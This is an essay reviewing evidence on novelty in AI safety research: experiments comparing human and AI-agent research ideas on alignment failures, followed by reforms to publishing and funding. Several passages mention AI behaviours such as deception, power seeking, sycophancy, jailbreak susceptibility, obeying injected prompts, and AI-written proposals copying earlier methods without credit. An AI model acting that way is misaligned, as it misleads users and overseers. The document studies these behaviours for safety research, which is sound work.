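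If the extension made no difference, the nine-week deadline would be a poor explanation for modest projects. A similar test could give some established researchers several years of unrestricted money, which would show more about the rest of the field. If those given the money kept choosing the same kinds of project, critics would have to look for the cause in training, taste or the difficulty of the problems.

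## Experiments comparing research ideas from people and AI systems

AI agents don't have careers to protect, so their research ideas offer an indirect test of whether career incentives make research incremental. If agents also stay close to known methods, those incentives can't be the whole explanation. The test is imperfect because language models learn from papers by people who had these incentives. But agents cost so little to run that researchers can collect hundreds of their proposals on a single problem, which is rarely possible with people.

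### Ideas that looked new until someone carried them out

The best-known comparison is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They asked 49 specialists in language processing to write one idea each, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce ideas on the same seven topics, one of which was safety. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style. Expert reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea rated its novelty from 1 to 10, giving the AI ideas an average of 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84.

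Most of the human participants had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they considered it only slightly better than their typical past idea. The AI system generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct.

In a follow-up a year later, Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas from the first study to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. When reviewers scored the papers, the scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. This closed the original gap, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. It is easier to make a familiar method sound new in a plan than in a finished paper.

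For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts found that 24 per cent either matched the method of an earlier paper step by step or borrowed heavily from one, without credit. Automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching this. The study doesn't show that AI systems copy more than people do, because that would require an equally thorough search for the sources of human proposals. But reviewers don't usually look for copying this carefully, so their novelty ratings probably miss some of it.

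### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

These experiments used models now well out of date, and safety was at most a small part of them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* compares safety ideas directly and uses much stronger models. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues chose ten alignment failures with public benchmarks, including deception, jailbreaks, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

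Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Other agents had already surveyed the literature. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, wrote a short paper describing a training method, and used the method to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result on a forum that all five could read. The rules banned training on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model.

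The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before this training, and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which rewards methods that work on all of them. For instance, a method that closes 60, 60 and 5 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 42 per cent but a geometric mean of 26 per cent. If the model's score fails to improve on even one benchmark, the method scores zero.

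The 30 human ideas came from 28 researchers and covered seven of the ten failures. All the researchers had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and a second expert reviewed each submission before Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues implemented it.

The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On three failures, no human idea scored above zero without clearly damaging the model's general abilities.

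This result doesn't show that the agents had better ideas. The agents could try again after seeing a score, while the researchers submitted a plan and never learned how it performed. About 150 agent methods were also scored per failure, compared with about four human ideas, so luck probably inflated the agents' best score more. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

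They also ran a fairer test of whether human ideas help, comparing 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. The agents in both sets had access to the same survey of published research, so the test shows only that one more human idea made little difference.

### Agents converged on the standard methods

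Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, and those proposed for the same failure were very similar. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95 per cent trained the model to prefer one answer over another, mostly with direct preference optimisation.

To measure diversity, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues sorted the methods into families and calculated the Shannon entropy:

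H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is each family's share of recent methods. With eight families, H is 3 bits if all are equally common and 0 if only one is in use. In an experiment on jailbreaks, some teams began with five different human ideas and others with a single shared one. The first group started out more diverse, at 1.9 bits against 1.5, but lost the advantage within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, every type of team was near 0.4 bits, which is roughly what results when ten of the last eleven methods belong to the same family.

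So a shared literature and a shared score can produce convergence without any career incentives. Many human researchers work under similar conditions when they compete on a benchmark. The experiment's design probably added to the convergence, because the agents read one another's results and could extend one another's code. Convergence did not visibly lower the scores. Agents that explored more widely scored no better, and on two failures the agents switched to a different standard technique once it started to score higher.

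The study's four ideas per failure are too few to show whether people would have converged less. On deception, the best human idea and the best AI method both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as the target. The AI method mainly added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. The human idea instead concentrated training on the prompts where the model had given dishonest answers under pressure.

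The agents' methods also grew more complicated over time. Later methods scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. Much of the added complexity may therefore have made the methods look more original without improving them.

### What happened when novelty was compulsory

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had language models rate the novelty of ideas on two scales. Dissimilarity measures how far an idea is from published work, and surprise measures how unlikely it is that a researcher who knew the literature would think of it. For example, an idea that nobody has published only because it is too obvious can score high on dissimilarity and low on surprise.

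| Score | Dissimilarity | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Essentially a published technique | The field's default method |
| 21–40 | A close variant of one | An obvious combination |
| 41–60 | Known techniques with a substantial new part or combination | A sensible adaptation that is not immediately obvious |
| 61–80 | Most parts have no close published counterpart | A combination or part that most researchers would not try |
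| 81–100 | Nothing similar in the literature | A new mechanism |

Three Claude models rated each idea twice. They could search the web and had to name the papers they compared each idea with. Their instructions were to give most solid but incremental publishable work a surprise score between 41 and 60.

In two further runs, agents could train a model only if a judge rated their method above 60 for surprise. They could resubmit as often as they liked. The winning methods had these novelty scores:

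| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| AI method, no novelty requirement | 39 | 42 |
| AI method, novelty required | 64 | 66 |

Without the requirement, the human and AI ideas were almost equally novel, and all four novelty scores fall near the line between a close variant and a more substantial idea. This is rare direct evidence about the novelty of safety ideas, and it fits the view that much safety work is incremental. But the researchers were trying to raise scores on known benchmarks, which encourages incremental ideas.

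The rise to 64 and 66 is less informative, because the filter was built to produce it. The model that enforced the requirement was also one of the three judges. The judges and agents were all Claude models, so their standards for what sounds original may be similar. Other LLM judges have scored good writing as novelty. A panel of human experts would be a useful check.

Requiring novelty did not lower performance on the benchmarks. The new sycophancy method beat the ordinary one, and the new power-seeking method matched it. The researchers then used Petri, an auditing tool in which another model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. In these audits, the new power-seeking method was much safer than the ordinary one, but the new sycophancy method was worse than the ordinary one and barely improved on the model's original behaviour. With only one run for each type of failure,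 either result could be due to chance. Requiring novelty may lead agents to good methods they would otherwise overlook, but those methods may not work outside the benchmarks.

The approach depends on having several good benchmarks. When agents tried to improve a single prompt-injection benchmark, which tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, they closed 70.9 per cent of the gap. The same method closed only 2.0 per cent of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 11.9 per cent on another. frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people still have to decide which measures are worth maximising. Deceptive alignment had no benchmark when Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019, so a system like this would have had no measure to maximise.

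### Experts often disagree about which proposal is better

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton studied an earlier stage of research, choosing which proposal to pursue. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 safety proposals in response to 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers to score the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

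Researchers in different pairs agreed on the better proposal 53 per cent of the time before discussion and 49 per cent afterwards, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues kept only the revised judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. For the final benchmark, they also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that other researchers would match the chosen answer for these pairs 77 per cent of the time. Because this estimate covers only clear cases, it is weak evidence of how well experts judge a typical proposal.

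According to an AI classification of the discussions, 23 per cent of the disagreements came from different expectations about what would work, and 21 per cent from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of finishing. In 17 per cent, one researcher had misread the proposal. The researchers had 90 minutes to score about fifteen proposals, or about six minutes each. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

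The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60 per cent of pairs, and the worst on about 41 per cent. Even 60 per cent is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would be expected to score about that. Fable 5's improvement from 48 to 60 per cent with more reasoning effort is harder to attribute to luck. But newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 5 scored 51 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the oldest models in the comparison, scored 56 per cent.

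The models scored poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to. Their choices also seemed to reflect different criteria from the researchers'. Baig and colleagues asked five leading models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but only −0.22 to 0.12 with the models' own. The researchers also tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as less likely to be finished by a small team. These results don't suggest a preference for low-risk, incremental work, although researchers may favour a difficult project in a comparison and still be unwilling to spend four months on it.

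Baig and colleagues also ran a small blind trial. In December 2025 they entered the best two of 40 AI-written proposals in a real selection round for a safety fellowship. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

### Designing experiments and choosing questions

Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. A separate coding agent ran the experiments each model designed, so that programming skill would not affect the result. The score compares how much computing a model and an expert need to reach the same result, so a model that needs half as much as the expert scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each problem (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth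 as much as the experts'.

In political economy, Hall and Myers (2026) similarly found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those published by a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

The tests may partly explain why AI systems seem able to do research but seem to lack judgement about what to research. Anyone can score the result of an experiment, but the only standard for a choice of question was expert opinion, and the safety researchers often disagreed. No model can reliably predict preferences that are mostly noise. A better test would fund a random sample of proposals, including ones that reviewers disliked, and check whether people or models had predicted which would turn out well.

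### Novelty as a signal of quality

An original-sounding proposal used to be decent evidence of ability, because writing one usually took time and knowledge of the field. An AI agent can now produce one for a few dollars. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. Five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, or roughly $6 for each of 150 scored methods, excluding the computing needed to train the models.

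When proposals are easy to produce, a reviewer's approval is weaker evidence of quality, even if the reviewer is as careful as before. For example, a funder might receive 100 proposals, 20 of them good, and have reviewers who call 80 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the others novel. The reviewers would then label 16 good proposals and 24 others novel, so 40 per cent of the proposals with that label would be good. If 900 AI-written proposals then arrived, 5 per cent of them good, the share would fall to about 16 per cent. The funder would have 52 good proposals labelled novel instead of 16, but would have to find them among more than 330. Conferences that limit submissions face much the same problem.

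Automated novelty checks can make matters worse if people use them as a target. If an idea deserves a score of 40 and the judge's ratings typically vary by 10 points, the idea has about a 2 per cent chance of scoring above 60 if rated once. With 50 similar ideas, the chance that at least one scores above 60 rises to 68 per cent. Liu and Zhai warn that automated research systems could end up optimising for ideas that only look novel.

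The unreliability of novelty ratings matters more when ideas take longer to test. If an experiment takes half an hour, researchers can skip the rating and see what works. They most need a way to choose in advance when a project takes months, as theoretical alignment work often does, but early impressions of novelty are least reliable for such projects. In Si and colleagues' follow-up, the AI ideas lost their advantage only after people had spent more than 100 hours on each. Searching for earlier work, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did, is quicker, but it still takes specialists' time, and AI systems can produce proposals much faster than specialists can check them.

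## Reforms to publishing and funding, and the evidence for them

If specialists have little time to check research, publishers can reward people who check it or limit how much there is to check. Funders can reduce the harm a failed project does to the researcher. Few of these reforms have had a proper trial, and hardly any trials have involved AI safety.

### Journals that do not ask for novelty

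*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal founded in 2022, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of its readers would be interested. A paper does not have to be new or important. This weakens the incentive to oversell, because modest claims are easier to support. The journal also invites replications and gives good ones a special certificate. A report that a safeguard withstood 3,000 attacks, which fits none of the NeurIPS categories well, would suit TMLR.

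Nobody appears to have compared TMLR's papers with similar conference papers, so the case for TMLR rests on argument and precedent. *PLOS ONE*, which has used a similar standard since 2006, published more than 30,000 papers in 2013. That shows both the demand for such a journal and how many correct but minor papers it can attract. Reviewers may also keep their old habits. One researcher who sent TMLR a critical study had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers before the journal accepted it.

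Alignment researchers have also started their own venue, *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a conference journal meant to connect the Alignment Forum with academia. Its first issue had nine workshop papers. The journal's reviewers are more likely to know the forum literature and notice a repeated idea, but they are also more likely to know the author, which could make an already insular field more insular.

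### A place for refutations

The story about TMLR comes from *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that conferences have no good way to correct papers they have accepted. Critics usually turn to blogs or social media, where few readers of the original paper will see the criticism. One critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples has about 2 per cent as many citations as the paper itself. Under the proposal, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would review critiques separately, let the criticised researchers respond, and link each critique to the original paper.

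One of the proposal's cases is an ICML 2023 Outstanding Paper that presented a new optimisation method. Francesco Orabona, who co-wrote the proposal, responded to the paper that its core contribution was eight years old and that stronger guarantees already existed. Yet the proposed rules would reject critiques that only challenge attribution, so someone who found that a safety method was an old one renamed would have to show something more, such as that the older version works better.

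The evidence consists of cases like this, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience. They suggest a pilot, and their main precedent is the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, which the conference created because its main track gave people too little reason to publish such work.

Refutations can be wrong too. One team reported that a defence against altered images was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised the claim. If only failed replications were published, mistaken refutations would make up a larger share of published replications. For example, if 90 of 100 published claims are true and replicators reach the right answer nine times in ten, they will wrongly refute nine true claims and correctly refute nine false ones, so half of the published refutations will be mistaken. Readers could judge the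 refutations better if they also saw the 82 successful replications. Schaeffer and colleagues would accept replications, but they would give the most credit to papers that overturn widely held beliefs. Safety research also needs to reward people for confirming that something works.

### Review before the results are known

For a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the method before the researcher collects data, and the journal agrees to publish whatever the result, including a null one. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers. Part of the gap reflects which hypotheses researchers chose to test in each format, since many of the registered reports were replications and researchers may pick the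 format for hypotheses they doubt.

Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to rate registered reports alongside ordinary papers on similar topics. On a scale from −4 to 4, registered reports scored 0.99 higher for rigorous methods. They scored 0.13 higher for novelty, which is indistinguishable from no difference, so there is no sign that registration made the work less original. Researchers had chosen their own format here too, so better researchers may have been more likely to choose registration.

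Gross and Bergstrom's theory suggests caution about registered reports, because their reviewers judge a plan, as grant panels do, and may dismiss a study whose outcome they think they already know. NeurIPS hosted workshops on registration in 2020 and 2021, but timing is also a problem, since a company can replace a model while reviewers are still discussing how to test it. The format suits a fixed question, such as whether a safeguard survives a new kind of attack. It would not have helped anyone discover emergent misalignment, which nobody was looking for, but it would suit a second team trying to confirm the finding.

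### Navaie's code for safety claims

Navaie proposes a broader code with eight principles, covering disclosure, complete reporting, claims that match their evidence, independent verification, durable storage of data and models, adversarial testing, uncertainty and relevance to decisions. The requirements grow with what depends on the claim:

| Type of claim | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Exploratory idea | Label conjectures, list uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
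| Empirical claim meant to guide research | Write the analysis plan in advance, report null results, release what others need to repeat the study |
| Claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures | Obtain an independent replication or adversarial test, and publish a report on attempts to break the method |
| Claim used to justify releasing a system or making policy | Follow all eight principles, apart from documented exceptions for hazardous information |

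Full publication could help attackers, so the code lets researchers redact material, delay it or share it only with vetted outsiders. A committee has to sign each restriction, record it in a public log and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. One weakness is that the lead researcher sits on that committee. Outsiders can, however, appeal to a new committee.

Navaie expects people to treat some of the code as a box-ticking exercise, and proposes seven countermeasures. One is to pick papers at random for independent verification. Checking one paper in ten would take about a tenth of the work of checking them all, and a researcher who published five unsound papers would still have a 41 per cent chance of having at least one checked.

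In a trial on eight alignment papers, coders applied the scoring system fairly consistently, with a kappa of 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Consistent scoring does not show that the code improves research, which no one has tested yet. If only one laboratory adopts the code, it may look worse than rivals that don't report their failures. Researchers could avoid the stricter rules by calling a safety claim exploratory, so a funder or conference should assign the category.

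### Limits on the number of papers

The preprint server arXiv, where much machine learning research first appears, has limited each submitter to two papers a month since 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv also received almost 9,000 requests for help in September 2026. The technology writer 闻乐 (2026) reports that the main AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years. arXiv has also complained about thin papers and "salami" papers, in which researchers split one project into several submissions.

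A cap targets slicing directly, because a researcher who can post only two papers a month has less reason to split one result into four papers. But the blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns submitting.

Despite the cap, the server received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 per cent more than in September, compared with average growth of almost 3 per cent a month over the previous two years. One month's figures cannot show that the cap failed, since submissions might have risen faster without it. A better test would check whether people who used to submit more than two papers a month now write fewer, or write as many and have co-authors submit some of them.

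Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the time volunteers have for moderation. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, which makes it riskier to submit unusual work that a moderator might reject. A further concern for safety research is that researchers near the limit will probably drop replications and null results first, because these bring the least credit.

Restrictions on submissions can affect some researchers more than others. In 2025 arXiv began to require peer review for review and position papers in computer science. The Decoder noted that the rule did not affect ordinary research papers, including those on the effects of technology on society. Stephen Casper, quoted by MEXC, objected that young people and those without much computing power write a disproportionate share of review and position papers. Much early work on new safety problems is published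 in these kinds of papers.

Conferences also limit submissions. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, allows 25 papers per author, a limit too high to affect most people. Its new rule for 2027 will affect more newcomers by allowing each author to submit only one paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) has made the most extensive changes. For 2027, it limits each author to five submissions, shows reviewers the authors' names and makes every submitted paper public. Because its organisers worry that AI tools let people solve important problems without understanding them, STOC also requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's instructions let them reject a paper solely for a poor talk.

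The organisers call these policies experiments. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years, and STOC's public list has 1,665. Submissions still doubled under the rules, but other conferences were also growing quickly, and there is no STOC 2027 without the rules to compare with. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take nearly 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours per person if the 99 committee members split them equally.

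A talk is a reasonable test of whether somebody understands a theoretical alignment paper, but it gives little evidence of whether the idea is new. Showing reviewers the authors' names is riskier because it can sway their recommendations. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) randomly varied which author's name, if any, reviewers saw on the same finance paper. Of the reviewers who saw a Nobel laureate's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 65 per cent of those who saw a little-known researcher's name and 48 per cent of those who saw no name. A safety conference that copied STOC's rules could withhold the videos until reviewers had scored the papers without seeing the authors' names.

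### Longer grants and partial lotteries

Funding people instead of projects lets researchers abandon a failing idea without losing their income. The comparison of HHMI scientists with other biologists is still the best evidence that this leads to more exploration, though it cannot separate the effect of longer grants from that of larger ones. In AI safety, a long grant could also keep someone working on a problem that newer models have made irrelevant. Funders who choose people are likely to favour researchers with a track record, which does little to help newcomers.

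A partial lottery is meant for the proposals that reviewers can't reliably rank. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants. Reviewers check whether each proposal is viable and could transform its field, and a random draw decides among those that pass. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when proposals near the cut-off are too close to separate. From 2017 the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany used both a jury and a draw in its programme for bold ideas. The jury picked its favourites, and the draw awarded further grants among the other good proposals.

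The premise has good support. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found essentially no agreement between reviewers on the same application. There is much less evidence on how lotteries affect research. Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants to the New Zealand scheme. Of those who replied, 63 per cent accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants and 40 per cent accepted one for other grants. Most also said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, so the hoped-for time saving may be small.

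A lottery cannot increase funding for unconventional research if cautious reviewers decide which proposals enter it. The New Zealand scheme addresses this by requiring proposals to be judged transformative before they enter the draw. AI-written proposals are a newer threat because they take little effort to write, and anyone who gets ten passable proposals into a draw has ten chances of winning. A safety funder would need to limit each person to one entry.

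### Champions and independent funders

Some funders let a single reviewer overrule the rest, which counters the tendency of averaged scores to favour safe proposals. In the Danish Villum Foundation's programme for unusual ideas, applicants are anonymous and each reviewer can have one proposal funded even if the others disagree. In AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund similarly favours projects that excite at least one adviser over projects that every adviser mildly likes. No published trial appears to show whether projects chosen this way turn out better.

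Adding independent funders would also give unusual ideas more chances. Suppose that each funder has a 20 per cent chance of liking a proposal. With five funders who judge independently, the researcher's chance of support rises to 67 per cent. If all five think alike, it is still 20 per cent, so extra funders help only if their opinions differ. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes one grantmaker's focus on technical work ambitious enough to apply to strongly superintelligent systems, which is the kind of firm and unusual preference that adds variety.

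The same arithmetic applies to harmful projects. If each of five funders has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a good one, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one will fund it. Most safety research carries little risk of harm, but a project that builds stronger automated attacks might be dangerous. A champion or a lone funder should be able to overrule doubts about whether an idea will work, but not a warning that it is dangerous.

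Separate funders may still run short of money at the same time. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and reported that it depended on two companies' stock market listings. One of the companies, Anthropic, has since listed. Chen asked how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years, and one commenter passed on Claude's estimate of 10 per cent. A funder that promises five-year grants should set the money aside at the start, or hold it in assets that don't depend on AI.

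### Prizes and payment afterwards

A prize suits a funder who can recognise a solution but can't predict who will find it. Past alignment prizes have produced useful concepts and data more often than solutions.

Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano launched the AI Alignment Prize in 2017 and gave out $15,000 in its first round. The top entry was Scott Garrabrant's account of the different ways a measure fails once people optimise for it, which he and David Manheim later developed into a paper. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make a model report the information it has learned. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. However, it could describe how each of the main approaches might fail, and the problem remained open.

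The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Judges awarded 11 third prizes and no first or second prizes. The contest was a cheap way to collect surprising results, but when Jason Wei and colleagues tested still larger models, performance kept falling with size on only four of the 11 tasks.

None of these contests had a comparison group. In science generally, Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi (2021) found that topics associated with a prize later had 40 per cent more papers than similar topics. Prize committees may choose topics that are about to grow, and an increase in papers on a topic does not show that the papers are more original.

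Prizes also leave the researcher with the risk. Retroactive funding tries to solve this by promising to pay for valuable work after it is finished, so that investors will support it beforehand. If a project has a 15 per cent chance of earning a $1 million payment, an investor could offer the researcher up to $150,000 now without expecting a loss. But because a payment can't fall below zero, a project with the same chance of success and an equal chance of doing serious harm would look just as attractive to the investor, unless the funder commits in advance not to reward reckless work that happened to succeed.

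### The case against rewarding novelty

Safety researchers have good reasons to resist reforms that only demand more new ideas. Each new defence adds a claim that nobody has independently tested, and the history of defences for image classifiers suggests that many of these claims will be false. Funding fifty replications might reduce danger more than funding fifty new methods.

Rewarding novelty scores would be worse still, because they are easy to manipulate. A paper that cites one article from each of 20 journals that often appear together has 190 journal pairs, all conventional. If the researcher adds two irrelevant articles from distant journals, 41 of the 231 pairs, or 18 per cent, are unusual. This is enough to push the 10th percentile below zero while the median stays high. Those two citations give the paper the profile that Uzzi and colleagues associated with the most hits. A researcher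 could also raise a disruption score by leaving references out.

Scientists respond to such rewards. Alberto Baccini and colleagues (2019) found that Italian research cited other Italian work increasingly often after a 2010 reform made promotion depend partly on citation counts.

Safety research still needs new ideas, but the argument for verification affects which reforms to prefer. Registered reports and longer grants reduce the penalty for a null result or a failed project without rewarding anyone for seeming original. The lower penalty helps both researchers who replicate earlier work and those who attempt hard problems.

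### Ranking the reforms

No randomised trial has shown that any of these reforms makes research more original or more reliable. The ranking orders them by how directly the evidence measures their effects on research, and the lower-ranked reforms are close in rank.

| Rank | Reform | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Longer grants to people | Matched comparison of biologists over many years | Combines time, freedom and money |
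| 2 | Registered reports | Two comparisons with ordinary papers | Researchers chose the format |
| 3 | Prizes | Growth of prize-winning topics, and several alignment contests | Measures attention more than quality |
| 4 | Partial lotteries | Studies of reviewer disagreement, and a survey of applicants | Little on the research that follows |
| 5 | Limits on volume | Submission counts after the new rules | No comparison group, and no visible fall |
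| 6 | Journals that don't require novelty | Experience at *PLOS ONE* and TMLR | No comparison of papers |
| 7 | Refutation tracks and Navaie's code | Individual cases, and a test of consistent scoring | Untested as reforms |
| 8 | Champions and more funders | Argument and examples | No measured outcomes |

A reform ranks low when there is little evidence for it, but it may still be worth trying if it is cheap. A conference could run a refutation track at little cost and close it after two years. Five-year grants have the most evidence of these reforms, but they still need better evidence because they commit far more money.

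### A trial for a safety funder

A large funder could test longer grants in a randomized trial. It would invite applications from people who had already completed a piece of safety research, reject unsound or dangerous proposals after review, and randomly assign the remaining applicants to two groups. One group would receive ordinary project grants of $150,000 for a year, renewable twice if the project made progress. The other would receive the same amount each year for three years, with freedom to change topic and no review until the end. Because the annual amount is the same, the trial would separate the effects of security and freedom from the effect of extra money better than the HHMI study could.

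The main outcome would be the share of researchers whose largest project was ambitious. Specialists would judge each project's ambition from a description of the work done, with names and grant terms removed. Plans would be a poor guide, because researchers sometimes spend a grant on something else, as Mario Capecchi did.

Suppose ambitious projects make up 20 per cent of the work under ordinary grants and 40 per cent under long ones. With perfect judges, the trial would need about 80 researchers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But judges will make mistakes. If each is wrong about a fifth of the time and the majority of three decides, the measured gap shrinks to 16 percentage points and the trial needs about 140 researchers in each group. That would cost up to $42 million a year, roughly 4 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026,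 and nearly all of it would pay for research the funder might have supported anyway. Finding 280 suitable people would probably take several rounds.

The long grants would also avoid up to 280 renewal decisions, a real saving given the shortage of grantmakers that Hazell describes.

More ambition would not be worthwhile if the work were less reliable, so the funder should pay independent teams to repeat a random sample of the main results from both groups. It should follow everyone for at least six years, because the HHMI scientists took four or five years to pull ahead. When comparing results, it should keep people who leave for AI companies in their original group. If there are more good applicants than grants, the draw would also create an unfunded group, and Manifund's Trace database could help identify which of its members found money elsewhere.

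Before the draw, the funder should say publicly what result would change its policy. For example, it might extend long grants if they raised the share of ambitious projects by at least ten percentage points without lowering the share of results that held up. Otherwise a disappointing result would be easy to explain away, especially for a funder that had already said it wanted ambitious work.
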